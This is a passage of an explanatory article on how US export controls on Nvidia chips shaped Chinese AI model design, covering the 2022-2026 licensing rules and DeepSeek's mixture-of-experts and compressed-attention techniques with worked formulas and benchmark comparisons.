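# How US chip export controls affected the design of Chinese AI models

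## What did the United States restrict, and what does a language model need from a chip?

The United States has controlled the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that regulates exports, and for most of that time the government's default has been to refuse one. The rules mainly affect Nvidia, the American company whose processors most AI developers use. Chinese laboratories have kept releasing strong models despite the controls. DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a model that came close to the best American ones of the previous year.

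Many commentators connect the two facts by claiming that the controls changed the design of Chinese AI models in a way Washington did not intend, because developers short of chips learned to build models that need less calculation and less memory. Whether they are right depends a good deal on the details of the rules, which have limited different properties of a chip at different times. A shortage of one property favors different designs from a shortage of another.

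### How a language model works

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the model represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. To make a prediction, the model multiplies these vectors by large tables of numbers called parameters. The parameters start as random values, and a training procedure adjusts them. Large models today have from tens of billions to more than a trillion parameters.

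Almost all of these models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer has two parts.

The attention part brings in information from earlier in the text. For every token, the model computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with its own key and the key of each earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. The output for token t is the sum of a(t,s) × v(s) over all tokens s up to and including t, where v(s) is the value of token s and the weight a(t,s) is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d). Here q(t) is the query of token t, k(s) is the key of token s, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Attention lets the model connect a pronoun to a name that appeared a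 page earlier. The computation per token grows with the length of the text, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original transformer, this part holds about two thirds of each layer's parameters and does most of the calculation when texts are short. Designers therefore tend to change it when they want to reduce calculation, and tend to change attention to save memory.

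A language model uses chips in two phases. The first is training, when it processes huge amounts of text, many tokens at once, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly after each batch to reduce prediction error. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations. That counts two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections.

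Inference is the use of the finished model. It needs only about 2 × N operations per token, but the model must generate its answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. The model stores the keys and values of the preceding text in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, and it rereads this cache for each new token. The cache grows with the length of a conversation and with the number of people the system serves at once.

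### Four things a chip supplies

Calculation speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second, is the main factor in the cost of training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, its flagship chip of 2022, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that peak, a realistic rate, 2,000 H100s would finish the training in about three months.

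Memory capacity determines how much of a model fits on one chip. A parameter in 16-bit form occupies two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while an H100 holds 80. Running the model therefore requires two chips, which leaves some room for the KV cache. Training takes several times as much memory because it also stores gradients and running statistics for every parameter.

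Memory bandwidth is how fast data travels from that memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It is usually the limiting factor in inference. To produce one token for one user, the two H100s must read all 140 gigabytes of parameters. At 3.35 terabytes per second each, this takes about 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Engineers measure this balance by arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations performed per byte read from memory. An H100 can perform about 295 calculations in the time it needs to read one byte, but generating text for a single user requires about one per byte. Operators close most of the gap by serving many users together, so that a single pass over the parameters produces a token for each of them. This does not save reads of the KV cache in the same way, because each user has a separate cache and the chip must read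 them all.

Interconnect bandwidth is the speed at which chips exchange data. A server, or node, usually holds eight chips, and Nvidia's chips communicate within it over a link called NVLink. Traffic between servers usually runs over InfiniBand, a much slower network. When several chips share the work of a layer, they have to combine their partial results before the next layer can begin. At the H100's NVLink rate of 900 gigabytes per second, half of it in each direction, a chip sends 9 gigabytes in 20 milliseconds. At 400 gigabytes per second, also split evenly, sending the same data takes 45 milliseconds. The chip's arithmetic circuits are idle during the transfer unless programmers give them other work.

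### The 2022 thresholds and Nvidia's answer

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), appeared on 7 October 2022, and its chip controls took effect on 21 October. They covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions but excluding traffic to ordinary working memory. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. The rule's example of a chip at that limit performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Applications to sell covered chips to China faced a presumption of denial.

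These thresholds closely matched the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2020, which has a processing score of 4,992 and a 600-gigabyte link. The H100 scores more than 15,800. The test did not cover memory capacity or memory bandwidth. It also restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the restriction by keeping a chip below either one.

The fullest account of what happened next is *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a much slower Nvidia chip from 2017. Officials had seen that a company might design a chip to exceed one threshold and stay under the other, but they assumed this would take several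 years, as designing a new chip normally does.

Nvidia made the A800, a version of the A100 it could export to China, by slowing the interconnect on finished A100s to 400 gigabytes per second and leaving their processing power alone. It did this by blowing electrical fuses built into the chip. Manufacturing defects are common in advanced semiconductors, so designers include spare components and fuses, and the manufacturer can blow a fuse to switch off a faulty part and still sell the rest. The H800, the next generation's counterpart to the A800, took some minor re-engineering. It matched the H100 in calculation speed and memory.

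Both chips met the letter of the rule, so the government had to change the rule to stop the sales. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the administration by December 2022, but the correction came only in October 2023. According to the second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the public comment period on the first rule, received 43 comments, and consulted its industry advisory committees about new parameters. These steps explain some of the delay, but hardly a full year of it.

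Nvidia's disclosed sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023 exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI. CSIS cites reporting by the news site The Information that there was effectively no market for large-scale smuggling in this period, because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. The account of what officials believed relies on unnamed sources, but anyone can confirm the loophole by comparing the two thresholds with Nvidia's specifications. DeepSeek bought H800s and used them to train DeepSeek-V3, the model that earned it a reputation for low cost.

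### October 2023: from links to calculation

The second rule took effect on 17 November 2023. It replaced the interconnect test with two measures of computing performance, so slowing a chip's links no longer exempted it from the controls. Total processing performance, or TPP, is essentially the same product of speed and bit length as in the first rule. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It is meant to stop sellers from replacing one large forbidden chip with several small permitted ones.

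Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported two tiers of thresholds. The stricter tier covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The Bureau said it wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were still useful for training. The A800 and H800 both had a TPP above 4,800, so their legal sale to China ended.

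Nvidia again designed a chip to comply with the rule, the H20. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, with most of its computing power disabled. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just under the second tier's thresholds. Because the new rule did not restrict memory or the links between chips, Nvidia could restore the full 900-gigabyte-per-second NVLink and fit faster memory than the H100 had.

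### December 2024: memory

The third large rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), restricted high-bandwidth memory. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside the processor and supply most of an AI chip's memory capacity and bandwidth. The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and companies had to comply with its memory provisions from 31 December. It covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a narrow exception that lets suppliers with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries ship stacks below 3.3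 gigabytes per second per square millimetre without a licence, under certain conditions.

The control applied to high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate product, not to memory already packaged with a processor, and sales of the H20 continued. It hurt Chinese chip designers, above all Huawei, whose Ascend processors are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's. Nearly all high-bandwidth memory comes from two South Korean manufacturers and one American one. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next Ascend series would use its own high-bandwidth memory.

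The table compares the chips on the four properties, using the manufacturers' published peak values for the server versions. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main AI chip in 2025.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 | about 750 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 128 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
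| Interconnect bandwidth (gigabytes per second, both directions) | 900 | 400 | 900 | about 780 |

The H800 differs from the H100 in only one row of the table. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's calculation speed but equals or beats it in every other row. The training run that took three months on H100s would take about 20 months on 2,000 H20s. The H20 is much better at generating text than its calculation speed suggests, because its memory is faster than the H100's and it needs only about 37 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, compared with 295 for the H100. The 910C's peak figures are close to the H100's, but they don't measure the quality of the software that developers must use to reach them.

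### 2025 and 2026: licences given and withdrawn

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government restricted it by instructing Nvidia directly, without publishing a new rule. Nvidia told investors that from 9 April it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The October 2023 thresholds had ignored these properties. The licence requirement remained in force, but in July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China in return.

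The United States made a larger concession at the end of the year. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January 2026, made the change formal. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not qualify.

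The conditions capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. Applicants also had to report processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, whereas in 2022 the Bureau had measured two of these properties. The testing requirement meant that the chips passed through American territory, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

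Under the arrangement, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the shipments had stopped and that the company had no current plans for more. Reuters reported that she gave no reason. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said the halt was still in place at the end of the month.

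### November 2026: chips that never enter China

All of these rules governed where a chip went and who received it. A Chinese company could still rent time on a chip in someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia, but it could not freely buy chips for its own data centre there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China had needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world since 17 November 2023. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, describes renting from a foreign owner as a loophole that the next rule closed.

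The Bureau announced that rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It still works by controlling goods. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a few other places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share resources over a network count as one, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by dividing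 a customer's work among several sites.

The same rule extended the licence requirement for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau cited the risk of diversion and exempted many American-owned buyers. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau also took positions on whether earlier rentals of this kind were lawful, which Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge. Tao reports that China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the rule on 17 November, saying that it interferes with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies.

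## How does fine-grained mixture-of-experts reduce the computation a model needs?

The rule of six operations per parameter per token assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer with many parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters used to process a token are called its active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

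Other laboratories built large MoE models before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek's version is fine-grained, meaning it uses many small experts where earlier models used a few large ones.

### One token through the layer

The attention part of the layer delivers a vector u for the token. For each of its N experts, the router stores a vector e(i) of the same length, which training adjusts like any other parameter. The router compares u with each of these vectors and turns the results into scores that add up to one:

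s(i) = exp(u·e(i)) / Σ exp(u·e(j)), where the sum runs over all N experts j.

It then picks the k experts with the highest scores. The weight g(i) of a chosen expert equals its score s(i), and the weight of every other expert is zero. Only the chosen experts do any calculation. If F(i) is the output of expert i for this token, the output of the layer is

h = u + Σ g(i) × F(i).

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is two, and the router gives a token the scores 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The layer computes u + 0.50 × F(1) + 0.30 × F(2) and does not run experts 3 and 4. The next token may go to a different pair, and each layer has its own router. Any specialization among the experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them subjects.

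The router adds little computation. In DeepSeek-V3, it compares a vector of 7,168 numbers with 256 others, which takes about 1.8 million multiplications. A single expert has about 44 million parameters and so takes about 44 million multiplications.

### Smaller experts, and some that are always on

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, January 2024) described two weaknesses of MoE models with 8 or 16 experts. Each expert receives many kinds of tokens, so it has to store unrelated knowledge in the same parameters. Much knowledge is also useful for nearly all tokens, so several experts learn it separately, which wastes parameters.

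Fine-grained mixture-of-experts splits each expert into smaller ones. Each expert is a feed-forward network, which expands the token's vector to a larger inner width and then shrinks it again. Cutting the inner width to a quarter also cuts the expert's parameters and calculation to a quarter. A layer can then have four times as many experts and use four times as many per token, with the same total size and the same amount of calculation.

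Fine-grained mixture-of-experts helps by giving the router more ways to combine experts. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 combinations. After splitting each expert into four, the router chooses 8 from 64, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations. Dai and colleagues expected this to let each small expert specialize, because the model can combine narrower experts to process each token.

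For the second problem they set aside a few shared experts that process every token without going through the router, and reduced the number of routed experts per token to keep the cost constant. The layer's output becomes

h = u + Σ F(i) over the shared experts + Σ g(i) × F(i) over the routed experts.

With one shared expert, the router in the example chooses 7 of the remaining 63 experts. This reduces the number of possible combinations to about 553 million, an eighth of the earlier number, but gives the model a place to store common knowledge.

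### What the comparison experiments found

To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained several small models on the same 100 billion tokens with the same settings. The conventional MoE model used GShard, a design Google had published earlier, with 16 experts, 2 of them active. Both this model and the DeepSeekMoE model, which had 1 shared and 63 routed experts, had 2 billion parameters, 0.3 billion of them active. The table shows the computation for about 2,000 tokens, the prediction error on a collection of texts called the Pile (lower is better), and the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

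| Model | Trillion operations | Prediction error | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model (0.2 billion parameters) | 2.9 | 2.060 | 38.8 | 4.9 |
| GShard | 4.3 | 1.867 | 50.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 4.3 | 1.808 | 54.8 | 16.6 |
| GShard with experts 1.5 times as large | 5.8 | 1.808 | 54.4 | 15.7 |
| Dense model with 16 feed-forward networks, all active | 24.6 | 1.806 | 55.1 | 16.5 |

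GShard needed experts 1.5 times as large to match DeepSeekMoE. The model in the last row has about as many feed-forward parameters as DeepSeekMoE but uses all of them for each token, so its result is roughly the best one could expect from an MoE model of this size. DeepSeekMoE nearly matched that result with about 17 per cent of the computation.

Both changes seem to have helped. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved its results on most tests, and splitting the experts into two and then four parts brought further gains. The number of shared experts mattered little, with a prediction error of 1.808 for one, 1.806 for two and 1.811 for four. When Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in the finished model and activated one more routed expert in its place, the error rose from 1.808 to 2.414. That increase is weaker evidence for shared experts than its size suggests, because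 the model had been trained to rely on that expert for every token. Removing it was bound to do damage, even if a model trained without one would have performed well.

The savings held at a larger scale. DeepSeekMoE 16B has 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Dai and colleagues compared it with DeepSeek 7B, a dense model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The MoE model needed 40 per cent of the computation and scored higher on TriviaQA (64.8 against 59.7) and HellaSwag (77.1 against 75.4). It did worse on multiple-choice examinations such as MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects (45.0 against 48.2). Dai and colleagues attribute this to its small attention part, which has 0.5 billion parameters against 2.5 billion in the dense model. If they are right, the weakness comes from how they divided the parameters between attention and experts, not from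 the routing.

A preliminary model with 145 billion parameters had a lower prediction error than a dense model with 67 billion (1.876 against 1.905) while using 28.5 per cent of the computation. It again scored lower on MMLU, with 39.4 against 45.1. A version with half as many active experts had an error of 1.888 and used 18.2 per cent of the dense model's computation. These runs covered only 245 billion tokens, a small fraction of a full training run, so they are weak evidence of how the finished models would have compared.

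DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself and trained the rival designs, but the models shared their training text, so better data doesn't explain the better scores. The evidence that MoE saves computation is good, and the evidence that small experts beat large ones is reasonably good at the sizes tested. Chips handle very small matrices inefficiently, which limits how finely experts can be split, so Dai and colleagues did not split those in the 16-billion-parameter model any further.

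### Keeping all the experts in use

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Training improves only the experts that a token passes through, so an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on improves faster. Training then raises its scores further and it receives still more tokens, while the other experts stay close to their random starting values. Researchers call this routing collapse. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that the rarely used experts get too little training signal and the popular ones become bottlenecks. They become bottlenecks because, when the experts sit on different chips, all the chips must wait for the busiest one before the next layer can start.

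The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that developers add to the prediction error that training tries to reduce. For a stretch of T tokens it is

L = α × Σ f(i) × P(i).

Here f(i) is the number of tokens that chose expert i, divided by the number it would get under an even split, which is k × T / N. P(i) is the average score of expert i over the T tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With an even load, every f(i) is 1, and since the average scores add up to 1, the sum is also 1. If all tokens choose the same 8 experts out of 64, f(i) is 8 for each of them, and the sum approaches 8 as their combined average scores approach 1. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the scores of the overused experts.

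The penalty conflicts with the main goal of training, because a page of computer code may need the same few experts again and again, and the penalty pushes the router to send some of it elsewhere. Dai and colleagues set α to 0.01 in their small models but to only 0.001 in the 16-billion model, because they found that a higher value made that model worse without making it faster. In the 145-billion model, they spread the experts over four chips and added a second, stronger penalty for uneven loads between chips. A chip is equally busy whether its tokens go to one of its experts or to several, so this penalty leaves the router more freedom.

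*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to avoid most of the conflict. Each expert has a bias b(i), which starts at zero. The router picks the k experts with the highest s(i) + b(i) but weights their outputs by s(i) alone. After each batch of training text, a rule changes each expert's bias by a fixed step, down if the expert received more tokens than average and up if it received fewer. A step of 0.001 worked best in the paper's tests.

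In the earlier example, suppose that expert 2, which scored 0.30, is overloaded and expert 3, which scored 0.15, is underused. If this continues for 76 batches, their biases reach −0.076 and +0.076. Expert 3's adjusted score is then 0.226 and expert 2's is 0.224, so the token goes to expert 3, with its original score of 0.15 as the weight. The correction changes which experts run but does not enter the calculation that adjusts the model's parameters. The rule uses the load of earlier batches because counting the current text would leak information about later tokens into the processing of earlier ones.

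Wang and colleagues compared the auxiliary loss with the bias method on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert in a layer received on average 72 per cent more tokens than an equal share with the auxiliary loss, and 4 per cent more with the bias method. In the larger model, the excess fell from 52 per cent to 4 per cent. The bias method improved prediction only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, fell from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

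DeepSeek adopted the bias method for DeepSeek-V3 and kept a very weak auxiliary loss, with α at 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. It also changed the router to score each expert independently between 0 and 1, then divide the chosen experts' scores by their sum to get the weights. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes a larger test of the balancing methods, on two models with 229 billion parameters each. The model with the bias method solved more problems in programming (46.3 against 40.2 per cent on the HumanEval test) and school mathematics (74.5 against 70.7 on GSM8K), but did slightly worse on MMLU.

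In a smaller experiment in the same report, DeepSeek tried an auxiliary loss that penalized uneven load across a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, this gave a prediction error of 2.253, the same as the bias method, compared with 2.258 for the ordinary auxiliary loss. The pattern was the same in a 3-billion-parameter model. The gain in quality therefore seems to come mainly from letting individual texts use experts unevenly, and much less from removing the penalty.

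### The cost of one token

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. The first three are dense, and each of the other 58 has 1 shared expert and 256 routed experts. In each of those 58 layers, a token uses the shared expert and 8 of the routed ones. Each expert has 44 million parameters, so together the experts hold about 657 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but a token uses only about 23 billion of those. Every token also uses attention and the remaining parts of the model, which bring the active total to 37 billion.

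By the rule of thumb, training then takes 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. Most of the difference is attention's comparison of each token with earlier ones, which the rule leaves out. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta, the rule gives 2,430 billion and the paper reports 2,448 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has about two thirds more parameters than Llama but needs about a tenth of the computation per token. Even a dense model with 72 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, needs 394 billion operations per token.

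Reducing the computation per token is of little use if the model performs worse. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, the basic version of V3, before chatbot training, beat the basic version of Llama on MMLU (87.1 against 84.4) and on MATH, a set of competition problems (61.6 against 49.0). The two were almost level on TriviaQA, and Llama was slightly better at predicting the text of the Pile. This comparison can't show how much MoE contributed, because the models also differed in training text and many other techniques. The tests that kept the training text the same are better evidence of MoE's contribution.

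DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, and the main training run took about 54 days. A dense model that used as much computation per token as Llama would have taken about 17 months to train on the same text and chips at the same efficiency.

### The price in memory and communication

MoE reduces the computation a model needs but not the memory. Any expert may be used for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to be in the chips' memory. Even at one byte per parameter, they take up 671 gigabytes, and a server with eight H800s has only 640. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would require the same amount of computation in its layers and would fit on a single chip.

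The effect on memory bandwidth depends on the number of users. For a single user, the chips read only the active parameters for each new token, which saves a lot of bandwidth. When many people use the model at once, their tokens go to different experts and the chips read nearly all of them. Each routed expert in V3 handles 1 in 32 tokens on average. For each reading of an expert's parameters to serve as many tokens as in a dense model, an operator therefore needs to process 32 times as many tokens at once. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, an expert usually processes no more than 256 tokens at a time when the model generates text, and memory access limits its speed.

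DeepSeek solved this by spreading the model across many chips, using at least 320 to generate text. In each layer, 256 chips each held one routed expert, and the other 64 held the shared expert and extra copies of the busiest routed experts. Operators periodically change which experts are copied, because users' requests are spread less evenly across the experts than the training text was. This arrangement suits a company with many customers much better than one with few.

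When experts are on different chips, each MoE layer has to send a token's vector to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back. Zhao and colleagues conclude that interconnect bandwidth sets the upper limit on how fast such a model can generate text. To reduce traffic between servers, V3 restricts each token to experts on at most four of them. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) similarly concludes that, with enough users and chips, experts can keep the arithmetic circuits about as busy as a dense model does, and that the remaining bottlenecks are the links between chips and uneven loads.

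The H800's limits don't fit well with the idea that the 2022 chip rules pushed DeepSeek toward MoE. MoE reduces computation, but the H800 still had its full computing speed. MoE also relies heavily on communication between chips, which the rules had slowed. The design makes more sense as a response to having too few chips, or too little money for them, than as a response to the H800's slower communication.

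### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek still uses this approach in its current models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. By the rule of thumb, training them takes about 294 billion and 78 billion operations per token, respectively, not counting attention. V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as V3 but only a third more active parameters.

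Both models still have small routed experts, one shared expert in each layer, and the bias method, with the same step of 0.001 and the same weak auxiliary loss. DeepSeek replaced the scoring function and dropped the limit on the number of servers per token after redesigning how it divides the work among chips. The first three layers, which were dense in V3, now have experts too, but a fixed rule chooses the experts based on the token's identity, without a learned router. DeepSeek also stores the routed experts in a 4-bit format, which takes half the memory of an 8-bit format.

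The experts are no longer getting finer, with an inner width of 3,072 in V4-Pro, up from 2,048 in V3. V4-Pro selects 6 of 384 experts, while V3 selects 8 of 256, so the number of possible combinations fell from about 410 trillion to about 4.3 trillion. Dai and colleagues used the number of combinations to motivate the design, but V4-Pro is the stronger model despite having fewer, so this number is a poor guide to quality once it is this large.

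Routing also caused trouble at this scale. While training V4, DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in the prediction error, which it traced to extreme values in the MoE layers that the routing seemed to make worse. In response, DeepSeek chose the experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer changed in step. This slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump. It also capped the values inside the experts. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these measures work.

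In tests of the base models, V4-Flash outscored V3.2, a late-2025 model with the same parameter counts as V3, on most measures while using about a third as many active parameters. It did worse on some programming and mathematics tests. DeepSeek credits better training text and other changes along with the architecture, so the result does not show how much MoE contributed. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that it is also a mixture-of-experts model.

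## How does compressed attention reduce the memory a model needs?

Mixture-of-experts changes only the feed-forward part of a layer. The attention part still stores and rereads the keys and values of the whole preceding text, and with long texts and many users this KV cache can take up more memory than the model's parameters. DeepSeek has shrunk the cache since 2024, first by storing a shorter vector for each token. Its later models also read only some of the stored vectors, merge neighbouring ones and share them among layers.

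### Why the cache limits speed

Each layer of a real model runs attention many times in parallel. Engineers call each of these parallel units a head. A head has its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can look for different things in the same text. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and every key or value is a list of 128 numbers. If each head stored its own keys and values, a single token would take up

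2 × 128 × 128 × 126 × 2 bytes = 8,257,536 bytes.

The first 2 stands for keys and values, and the last 2 is the size of a 16-bit number in bytes. A 100,000-token text would need 826 gigabytes for one user, more than the memory of ten H100s.

Zhao and colleagues explain that storing keys and values saves calculation but makes memory bandwidth the bottleneck. When the model processes a prompt, it handles many tokens together, so each key it loads is used for many queries. When it generates text, each head has only one new query. The chip reads two bytes for each number in a key and uses that number for one multiplication and one addition. This arithmetic intensity, about one operation per byte, is far below the 295 operations per byte the chip could perform.

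### Sharing keys and values between heads

Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed multi-query attention in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In Llama 3.1 405B this would divide the cache by 128, to 64,512 bytes per token. The drawback is that all the information later tokens can get from an earlier one must then fit into one key and one value per layer.

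Grouped-query attention, a compromise that Google researchers proposed in 2023, divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share their keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B uses it with 8 groups of 16 heads, which brings the cache to 516,096 bytes per token. The chip also uses each number it reads from the cache for 16 heads, so the arithmetic intensity rises to about 16 operations per byte.

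Zhao and colleagues mention two other ways to save memory. A model can keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens, which weakens its reasoning over long texts, or it can store keys and values with fewer bits per number. In its newer models, DeepSeek combines both with its own methods.

### One short vector for all heads

Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeek-V2 model in 2024, gives every head its own keys and values but computes them all from one short vector. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* sets out the steps. In V3, token s enters the attention part as a vector h(s) of 7,168 numbers. A matrix D, which training adjusts, shrinks it to a latent vector of 512 numbers:

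c(s) = D × h(s).

This step is the down-projection. In the up-projection, two more matrices for each head i expand the latent vector into that head's key and value, with 128 numbers each:

k(i,s) = A(i) × c(s) and v(i,s) = B(i) × c(s).

V3 has 128 heads per layer, so their keys and values contain 32,768 numbers in total. The model can compute all of them from the 512 numbers in c(s), so it only needs to store c(s).

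Rebuilding the keys of all earlier tokens at every step would be very wasteful. It would take about 8.4 million multiplications per earlier token in each layer, and the values would take as many again. The model can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. To decide how much attention the new token t pays to token s, head i compares its query q(i,t) with the key, and

q(i,t)·(A(i) × c(s)) = (A(i)ᵀ × q(i,t))·c(s),

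where ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the matrix change places. On the right-hand side, the matrix multiplies the query, which the model does once per new token. It can then compare the result directly with every stored latent vector.

A small example shows that the two sides are equal. Suppose c is (2, 1) and A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the key is (2, 1, 3). With the query (1, 2, 1), the score is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. Multiplying the query by Aᵀ instead gives (2, 3), and its product with c is also 4 + 3 = 7, so the model can get the same score by storing the two numbers in c instead of the three in the key.

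The same trick works for the values. If a(i,t,s) is the attention weight, the head's output is

Σ a(i,t,s) × B(i) × c(s) = B(i) × Σ a(i,t,s) × c(s).

The model adds up the weighted latent vectors, then expands only the total. Engineers call this absorption because they can merge A(i) into the matrix that produces the query, and B(i) into the matrix that combines the heads' outputs.

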